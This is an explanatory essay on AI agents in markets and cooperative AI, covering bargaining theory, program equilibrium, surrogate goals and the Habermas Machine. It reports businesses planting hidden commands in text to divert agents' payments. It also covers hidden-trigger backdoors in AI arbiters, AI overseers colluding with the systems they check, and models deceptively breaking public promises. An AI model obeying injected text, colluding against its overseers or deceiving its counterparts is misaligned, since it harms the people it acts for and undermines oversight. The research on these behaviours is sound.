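Businesses that compete for customers have more reason to deceive than colleagues who swap belongings. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes a simulated market with agents on both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

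Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V*, the value to the customer, at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 at the right restaurant gains $22. One who pays $15 at a restaurant without the live music they asked for loses all $15. The measure counts only customers' gains, so it treats a higher price as a loss even though the business receives the money.

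When the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. When the agents had to write their own searches, the leading models still did better than an imaginary customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing about the extras. The agents could ask questions to find out things that a menu doesn't show.

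Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which was set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes didn't improve.

This is partly because the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Across models, they chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. This does little harm when a good search has already removed the bad options, which helps explain the near-perfect results in the easier version. It costs buyers more when offers vary. If prices for the same meal are spread evenly between $15 and $25, the first offer averages $20 and the lowest of three averages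 $17.50.

The habit could also change how businesses behave. If a restaurant wins most of its orders by answering first, it has more reason to buy a faster computer than to improve its food or lower its prices. Bansal and colleagues did not let the businesses learn from experience, so the study could not test whether this would happen.

Researchers tested whether businesses could manipulate the agents through their descriptions. Some businesses made up awards or satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text that an agent would read, such as an order to always choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden commands often diverted all payments to the manipulator. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the made-up awards but sometimes obeyed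 the strongest commands.

Agents have improved since 2025, and designers can correct some of these faults without better models. A market could hold all offers for a minute, then show them together in random order, so that speed would bring no advantage. But better agents and better market design would not remove a difficulty that comes from bargaining itself.

### The limit set by private information

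A buyer usually doesn't know the lowest price a seller would accept, and a seller doesn't know the highest price a buyer would pay. Each may get a better price by pretending to be less keen than they are. When both do this, they sometimes fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can fully solve this problem. Babaioff, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, name four properties that no rule for trade between one buyer and one seller can combine:

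- efficiency: the sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- individual rationality: neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- incentive compatibility: neither party can gain by misreporting what the item is worth to them;
- weak budget balance: nobody outside the sale has to put in money.

An example shows why they conflict. Suppose the seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party knows only their own value. A sale is worthwhile when *v* exceeds *c*, which happens half the time. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the gain would average 1/6 over all pairs of values.

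One way to make both parties honest is to charge the buyer the value that the seller reports, and pay the seller the value that the buyer reports. Neither can improve their own price by lying, and a lie can only make them miss a good deal or accept a bad one. But the buyer and the seller each gain *v* − *c*, although the sale creates only *v* − *c* in total. Somebody else has to pay the other *v* − *c*, which also averages 1/6. No other rule that completes every worthwhile sale and keeps both parties honest needs a smaller subsidy.

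A rule can do without the subsidy if it gives up the least valuable sales. Let *k* be the smallest gain at which the rule allows a sale. The average gain it creates is then

(1 − *k*)²(1 + 2*k*)/6

and the average amount that the two parties must receive between them to stay honest is

(1 − *k*)³/3

The table compares these amounts for several values of *k*.

| Smallest gain allowed (*k*) | Worthwhile sales completed | Gain created | Amount needed for honesty |
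|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.10 | 81% | 0.162 | 0.243 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.40 | 36% | 0.108 | 0.072 |

The smallest *k* at which the gain covers the amount needed is 1/4, and this gives the best workable rule. The rule creates a gain of 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 possible if both parties told the truth. It loses nearly half of the worthwhile sales, but only the ones that would have gained the least.

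Better bargaining can therefore add only a limited amount. A shop that posts a fixed price of 1/2 creates an average gain of 1/8, which is 75% of the maximum. Moving from the fixed price to the best possible negotiation would raise that gain by 12.5%.

The limit applies when the parties can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile. If every buyer values an item at between $60 and $100 and every seller values it at between $0 and $40, both sides always gain by trading at $50. Competition also weakens the limit. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a later paper on the theorem, cites several results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because each person then has less influence on the price.

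Agents may therefore do more good by finding additional trading partners than by haggling better with one. For this to work, they would have to compare the offers they find, which the agents in Microsoft's experiment rarely did. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a separate transaction cost. Unlike the time people spend searching or writing contracts, it would remain even if communication took no time, effort or money.

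### Bargaining in a sealed box

Dafoe's sealed box addresses part of this problem. Two people's agents bargain inside it, and only a deal or a report of failure comes out. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that people who fear revealing too much bargain slowly and go to some expense to prove they could walk away. He thought the box could lead to many more agreements, with less of this waste.

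The box would help most when the parties expect to deal with each other again, or with each other's competitors. A company that wants to buy a smaller rival may be afraid to say how much it would pay, because that figure could reach other bidders if the talks fail. With a sealed box, people learn little more than that the talks failed. The parties can also explore deals that involve delivery dates and guarantees as well as price, without leaving the other side a record of what mattered to them.

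But information that never leaves the box can still affect the negotiation inside it. If a buyer's agent mentions that its owner needs a van by Monday, the seller's agent can ask for more money, and it would do so if it represented the seller faithfully.

Suppose the agents avoid this by following a fixed rule. Each reports its owner's limit, and if the limits overlap, the box sets the price halfway between them. A buyer would pay up to $80 and a seller would accept as little as $40. If both owners give their true limits, the price is $60. If the buyer instead tells the agent that the limit is $60, an honest agent will pass on that false number, and the price will fall to $50.

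Sellers have the same temptation. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, there is a pair of strategies from which neither party would want to depart. A buyer with value *v* reports

2*v*/3 + 8.33

and a seller with value *c* reports

2*c*/3 + 25

A buyer who would pay $80 then reports about $62, and a seller who would accept $60 reports $65. The box announces no deal, although a sale would have been worth $20. With these strategies, a sale happens only when it is worth at least $25, as under the best workable rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a simple bargaining game can do as well as that rule, so a well-designed box could complete as many worthwhile sales as any procedure can.

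The price also leaks some information from the box. A seller who reported $40 and sees a price of $60 can work out that the buyer reported $80. A fixed price would reveal less but lose more of the worthwhile sales.

To go beyond the limit, the parties would need a way to prove what a deal is worth to them. Dafoe suggested that both sides disclose their goals and alternatives to a mediator, and perhaps prove them. A seller could show the mediator a written offer from someone else, and a firm could show its accounts. The theorem would no longer apply to whatever the mediator could check, because that information would no longer be private. It is much harder to document how badly someone wants a particular house. An agent that had read its owner's messages for years might make a good estimate, but an owner who expected the agent to share that estimate would have a reason to keep the messages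 from the agent.

### How large the gains could be

Even with this limit, cheaper trade could make people considerably richer. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the economic case for this. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain much of how an economy is organised, including which work companies do themselves and which they buy from others. Many of these costs are for human labour, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

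Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents first where they already pay human intermediaries or rely on large matching platforms, as in property, recruitment and freelance work. Some of these tasks are much easier to delegate than others. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about schools, light, noise, the commute and many other things they would struggle to list. An agent that relies on a short interview can miss something important, as the duplicate snowboard shows.

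Agents could also make better kinds of market practical. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure for matching two groups, such as applicants and employers. Each applicant applies to their favourite job. Each employer keeps its favourite applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, until no one is rejected. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. Applicants also gain nothing by lying about their preferences. The procedure needs everyone to rank all their options, which few people would do for thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think an agent could produce the ranking from a person's description of what they want.

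None of this yields an estimate of the total gain, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as a question for future evidence. A simple example shows where the gain would come from. Suppose the possible gains from trade are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and arranging any trade costs $40. The 60% of trades worth more than $40 go ahead, and the net gain averages $18 for each possible trade. If the cost falls to $10, 90% go ahead and the average rises to $40.50. Of the $22.50 increase, $18 comes from savings on trades that would have happened anyway. The other $4.50 comes from new trades, which add less because they have the smallest gains of the trades that go ahead.

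The savings are real only if people disliked the work. In slides for the same paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about the pleasure of going out to buy an envelope.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes for much larger changes. He leads work on frontier policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines agents bargaining over harms that people now deal with through regulation or simply put up with. For example, residents' agents might charge a delivery truck for driving down their street. If the fumes do $2 of harm and a detour would cost $3, the truck's agent pays the charge and the truck drives through. If a child on the street has asthma and the harm is $5, the truck takes the detour. Neither a ban on trucks nor free access would give the right result in both cases.

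Bargaining of this kind needs courts to enforce the deals, as Krier accepts, and it also depends on people stating their losses honestly. For a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, Krier proposes that each owner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept and that all receive a common price, to remove the incentive to exaggerate. This works for most of the owners, but the one whose figure sets the price may still gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and one would accept $20,000, so that each receives $20,000 and the developer pays $200,000. If the developer would pay up to $250,000, the last owner could demand $25,000 and get it. If the developer would pay only $230,000, the same demand would stop the project, even though the owners' losses total only $110,000.

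Krier also proposes taxing the price each owner claims. At 1% a year, an owner who says it would take $1 million to win them over would pay $10,000 a year. This discourages exaggeration, but it also taxes owners who honestly report how much they value their street. The tax can get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit only because it is compulsory and can leave some owners worse off, so it gives up the voluntary participation that made bargaining attractive.

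The Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, has since described an experiment partly inspired by the essay, in which people at a temporary village get personal agents that propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Small trials like this are a sensible way to begin because a bad bargain over dinner does little harm.

### Congestion

When something becomes easier to do, people do more of it, and this can burden others. Shahidi and colleagues use job applications as an example. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 50 employers each have one vacancy. If each person applies for 5 jobs, an employer receives an average of 10 applications. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each employer receives 100, and an application no longer shows that the person particularly wants that job. Each applicant is still right to let their agent apply everywhere, since holding back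 alone would only reduce their own chances.

A reader commenting on Krier's essay similarly argued that some transaction costs are useful because a person's willingness to bear them reveals something about their preferences or abilities. AI interviewers might help employers handle the flood of applications. The commenter had been impressed by one but was unsure which side would win the resulting arms race.

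A small charge could restore some of the lost information. If an application costs $1, an agent should not send one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a job worth an extra $500 to its owner, because the expected benefit is only 50 cents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge AI systems for reading pages. Shahidi and colleagues expect more platforms to add charges or limits. A flat fee is harder on poor applicants than on rich ones, so a fixed number of free applications per person may be fairer, if the platform can tell people apart.

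### Who keeps the gains

Making trade easier may leave customers worse off even when it increases the total gain. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide, and three customers value it at $30, $24 and $15. A seller who must charge everyone the same price makes the most profit by charging $24. The first two customers buy, the seller makes $28 in profit, and the first customer gains $6. Suppose instead that the customers' agents reveal how much each customer would pay. The seller can then charge each customer almost as much as they value the service, so the third customer can buy too. The total gain rises from $34 to $39, but nearly all of it goes to the seller.

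An agent can protect against this by keeping its owner's limit secret, but such private information causes some sales to be lost. Competition gives better protection if customers' agents compare offers and sellers' agents don't learn to keep prices high together. However, Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making it easy to compare shops, and it didn't. Sellers can make their products harder to compare, perhaps even for agents. On the other hand, agents should be better than people at spotting a phone contract that will cost too much, so companies that profit from customers' mistakes may lose some of that income.

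The division of the gains also depends on what people start with. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* points out that Coase's theorem, the idea that people would reach an efficient outcome if bargaining cost nothing, does not address fairness. The initial rights determine whether a factory must pay residents for permission to pollute or residents must pay it to stop. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money now. The price would then reflect his poverty as much as the harm to him. Krier wants existing law to set the initial rights and democratic politics to change them.

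He is optimistic about inequality between agents, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The results with Opus and Haiku weaken that comparison. Shahidi and colleagues think the outcome depends on how much an agent improves with more computing power. If the improvement soon levels off, good agents could become cheap for everyone. If it continues, people may spend more on an agent when they have more at stake, and a large company that negotiates the same contract thousands of times could afford to spend far more on its agent than each of its customers could.

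Krier proposes that governments give people vouchers for agents or computing power, much as they provide public defenders. Vouchers would help people who could not otherwise afford an agent, but would not help them recognise a bad one. Free agents from shops and platforms might also steer customers towards whatever earns those companies the most. Independent testers could help people identify bad agents, for example by giving many agents the same bike to sell and publishing the prices they get.

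## Agents that make binding commitments

The agents in Anthropic's office market could trust that their deals would be honored because their owners were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. Many bargains have no such safeguard. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can both promise to cooperate, but if nothing enforces the promises, each still gains by breaking its own.

Language models often break such promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately stated its plan, publicly announced a move, and then acted. Where deception was most common, agents had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while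 others did not, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round to the last.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. However, the experimenters wrote the promises, so the models had not chosen to make them.

People make promises credible through contracts and reputation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts can't cover every eventuality and are expensive to enforce, and that reputation works only if others can see what a party did and the party cares enough about the future. Software offers another possibility because the owner of an agent can show the other side the program that will make the decision, while people can only describe what they intend to do.

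### Programs that read each other

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard, which Moshe Tennenholtz developed formally in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

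Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. So neither player has a reason to switch, even though they play only once.

The arrangement is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make the programs defect, so two companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. They could also get stuck in a worse equilibrium where both programs always defect, since neither company would have a reason to switch alone.

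A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe this design, known as DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. When two of these programs meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. Under a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate, provided they search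 long enough.

Proof-based cooperation is hard to achieve outside mathematics. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) points out that it has worked only for programs written in a specially designed logical language. In a 2013 tournament, entrants could write any program they liked, and each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

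### Cooperation through simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) introduces a simpler method. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

If ε is 0.05 and two copies meet, the first has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the second copy, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the first, and so on. Eventually, one of the simulated copies cooperates without running another simulation. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, as does each copy above it, up to the real program. Two copies therefore always cooperate. The chain has 1/0.05, or 20, levels on average, counting the real program as the first. It exceeds 100 levels about 0.6% of the time.

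A program that always defects does badly against this one. It gets 5 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates outright, and 1 in the other 95%:

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

It would have earned 3 by cooperating. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 in this match, only slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

A cleverer opponent might cooperate most of the time and defect occasionally. If it cooperates with probability *q*, its average payoff is

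1.2 + 2.75*q* − 0.95*q*²

This comes to about 2.34 when *q* is 0.5 and 2.91 when *q* is 0.9. It keeps rising, to 3 when *q* is 1, so the opponent can't gain by defecting even occasionally.

A smaller ε gives better protection but requires more computing. At 0.01, a constant defector gets only 1.04, but the chain of simulations averages 100 levels. With these payoffs, ε must be no more than 1/3, or an opponent could profit from occasional defection. The same limit appears in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move) is stable only if players value the next round at least 2/3 as much as the present one. The limits match because Oesterheld's program in effect plays tit for tat in an imagined repeated game, with each deeper simulation standing for an earlier round.

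Separately written versions can also cooperate, since two versions with different values of ε still form a cooperative equilibrium, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method does not extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. At an ε of 0.05, each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

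The program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, although its owner could get 5 instead of 3 by exploiting them. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld discusses how to avoid cooperating with such opponents. Cooperating with them is better for joint welfare, however, because exploitation lowers the total payoff.

### Language models that write and read programs

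Language models make these ideas easier to test because they can write programs and interpret those of others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that involve chance, such as Oesterheld's.

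Cooperation can survive occasional misreading. Suppose a program cooperates only with opponents it judges cooperative, and is wrong 12% of the time. A true cooperator scores 2.64 on average against it, while a constant defector scores 1.48. Defecting scores higher only when the error rate exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. But the programs in this test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool the reader. Deceptive code could push the error rate much higher.

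In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one of its own. The new programs then played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

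Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reported average payoffs rather than a single rate of cooperation. All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents to an extent the researchers describe as moderate. They also modelled what would happen if more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, agents that maximised their payoff always took over.

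These results are weaker evidence about the effect of visible code than they seem. The programs examined their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which respond to what the other player has done and work just as well when the code is secret. A comparison with hidden code would show how much visibility added.

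Glass removed both the code and the repetition. In his game, the first player has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the second or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short text in plain English, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every other and with itself, in both roles. The first player split the money in 55 of the 81 decisions, or 68%.

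The strategy that always kept the money came last, because only the strategy that always shared ever shared with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, because three of the conditional strategies took advantage of it. The winner shared with anyone who would share with it. When this strategy meets its copy, both sharing and keeping are consistent with its text, so logic alone doesn't determine which it should do, and Claude chose sharing.

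The result and its limits both come from the game's rules. A neutral model applied each strategy exactly as the other player had read it, so no player could show one text and act on another. The high rate of sharing also depends on which nine strategies Glass entered.

Visible programs are one of several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish parties. Vincent Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) covers the theory of several, including repeated play. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (2024) explains that in many of them, each party keeps to the arrangement because it would be punished for departing from it. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, models cooperated when they could use contracts or mediators, but repeated play helped much less when agents kept changing partners. The mediators worked much like visible programs,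 since each published its full plan before the players decided whether to let it choose for them.

### An arbiter that rivals build together

Both sides must also trust the mediator's owner, and rival governments may find no one they both trust. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe credited Shulman with an idea meant to solve this, in which the rivals' own AI systems would jointly build and check an arbiter.

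Dafoe cites the game theorist Robert Powell, who argued that nearly every failure to cooperate is a failure of commitment, because the parties could avoid it if they could bind themselves to obey an arbiter. An arbiter that both sides trusted could therefore help with almost any dispute, but it would need the power to enforce its rulings. If it ruled on how many missiles two countries could have, for example, they would have to give it some control over the missiles or the factories that make them, because otherwise they could ignore the ruling.

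Neither side would need to be certain that the arbiter was fair. Suppose two rivals dispute resources worth 100, and fighting is worth 40 to each. A fair arbiter would give each side 50, but one that secretly served the other side would give it nothing. Each side does better on average by handing over the decision than by fighting, as long as the chance that the arbiter serves its rival is below 20%. But neither side may be able to tell whether that chance is 1% or 50%.

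Seeing an AI mediator decide many earlier cases fairly, which Wiblin suggested as a basis for trust, would not rule out a backdoor. A mediator with a backdoor would also decide those cases fairly until something set off its hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of finding it.

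The inspectors would therefore have to understand how the arbiter works inside, or control how it is made. Building the arbiter from scratch helps with control, because both sides can approve the code and training data and watch the training. But a backdoor might still enter through data that looks harmless, or through the chips and software used for training. *Conditional Recall* adds that someone may change a program after the other side has inspected it, so the parties would also need to guard the finished system.

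The AI systems that do the checking must also be trustworthy. If their goals differ from their governments' goals, they could agree on an arbiter that serves the systems rather than the governments. Duclaux and colleagues found that simple programs with only partial information about each other cooperated more as they received more information. The researchers treat this as a warning that AI overseers could collude with the systems they oversee. The openness that rival systems need to build an arbiter could also make it easier for them to collude.

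Shulman's method therefore depends on safety research to find hidden behaviour and to align the systems that do the checking. Governments may also have reasons to make inspection harder. Wiblin raised the possibility that a country could plant backdoors in its own military AI so that a stolen copy would turn against the thief. Dafoe thought this might encourage alignment research, since thieves would want to detect the backdoors and owners would want to be sure that theirs still worked, but he also worried that it could make models more prone to subtle deception. A country known to do this would struggle to persuade a rival that a jointly built system had no backdoors.

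Dafoe hopes AI can help solve commitment problems but says people shouldn't count on it. According to Dafoe, Shulman expects very capable AI systems to become good at cooperating without a special research effort.

### Binding threats

An agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose the market is worth $500 to either of them and the advertisements would cost Bob $800. If Bob refuses, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $100 and gain her nothing, so Bob can ignore it. But if she shows him a program that will buy the advertisements automatically, he does better to leave and lose $500 than to stay and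 lose $800.

Bob could bind his own agent never to give in, which would protect him if Alice saw the commitment before making her threat. If both bind their agents before either has seen the other's program, the advertisements run, and Alice loses $100 and Bob loses $800. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and rushing to do so leaves less time to find a settlement.

Visible programs can also support very unequal bargains without any outside threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A's program cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. B's program always cooperates with A's program and defects against any other. A's average payoff is then 4.2 and B's is 1.2. Neither player can do better by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect and leave them with at most 1, so this unequal bargain is a program equilibrium.

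The ability to simulate other agents has a similar drawback. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues showing that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but in other cases can reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

### Making threats less harmful

One proposal assumes that threats will happen and aims to limit the damage when someone carries them out. A person gives their agent a surrogate goal, an additional aim meant to draw threats away from what the person values. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Bob tells his agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it would treat a threat to spend $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, which would not harm Bob, and have the same chance of getting her way.

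| | Bob leaves | Bob stays, advertisements run | Bob stays, Alice burns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | gains $500 | loses $100 | loses $100 |
| Bob | loses $500 | loses $800 | loses nothing |

If Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice can expect to gain $260 from either threat. Bob's expected loss is $620 when she threatens to advertise, but only $300 when she threatens to burn money. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that the agents' new instructions leave every principal at least as well off as before, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. Alice has no reason to object to the change, though she would have one if Bob's agent committed to never giving in. Bob also doesn't have to work out how much to pay her to leave him alone.

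Alice has no positive reason to switch threats either, since both bring her the same result. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but this would change the outcome if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal. Threats could also become more common, since a smear campaign may lead to a lawsuit or trouble Alice's conscience, while burning her own money does neither.

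The surrogate goal must also be credible. Bob would do best with an agent that only appeared to care about burned money, then refused to give in when Alice threatened to burn some. Alice will make the harmless threat only if she can rule this out, so hidden behaviour is an obstacle here too.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread rumours about his business. In the money-burning version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to decide whether to give in.

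Telling a model to adopt the goal worked badly. Additional training brought its responses to the two kinds of threat much closer together. So did dividing the task into three separate requests, which were to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The final request did not reveal that the original threat was harmless, so this could not influence the model's decision.

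The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for additional training. This matters because Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money preventing strangers from burning theirs.

These models are several generations old, and the experimenters had to shape their behaviour before the test. Some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. No agent in the experiment chose which threat to make. To find out whether surrogate goals protect people, researchers would need to test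 whether agents that make threats switch to the harmless kind.

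## AI that helps people reach agreement

People can also use AI to cooperate with each other, the setting where Shah had most hope for the field. One example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements that people who disagree can jointly accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK.

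The parties are human, but they face a familiar problem in cooperative AI. Their preferences partly conflict, and because nobody knows what the others would agree to, they may miss an arrangement that all of them would accept. The system helps with understanding and communication. Unlike the arbiter that rival AI systems might build, it can't bind anyone, and people are free to reject its drafts.

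### How it works

Groups of about five people discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
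4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

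The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other wins. The rule also handles near-duplicates, which could split their supporters' votes in an ordinary election and let a less popular statement win.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and the experiments took place in 2023, so the results come from a system much older than today's. Specialised training mattered more than size or age, because the system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions.

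### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where the human mediators took several minutes.

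The critiques helped. In their final choices, participants picked the revised statement about two thirds of the time. People might simply have liked a statement more after working on it, so in another experiment the system wrote some revisions without using the critiques. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, as much as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But views also converged when groups had preferred a human mediator's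 statement to the AI's, so the benefit may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI.

The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues used another language model to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much weight each side had in the group's statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, participants moved towards the majority on balance. Where a group initially disagreed, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

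A final test involved 200 people chosen to resemble the British public in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. Their views shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
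| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

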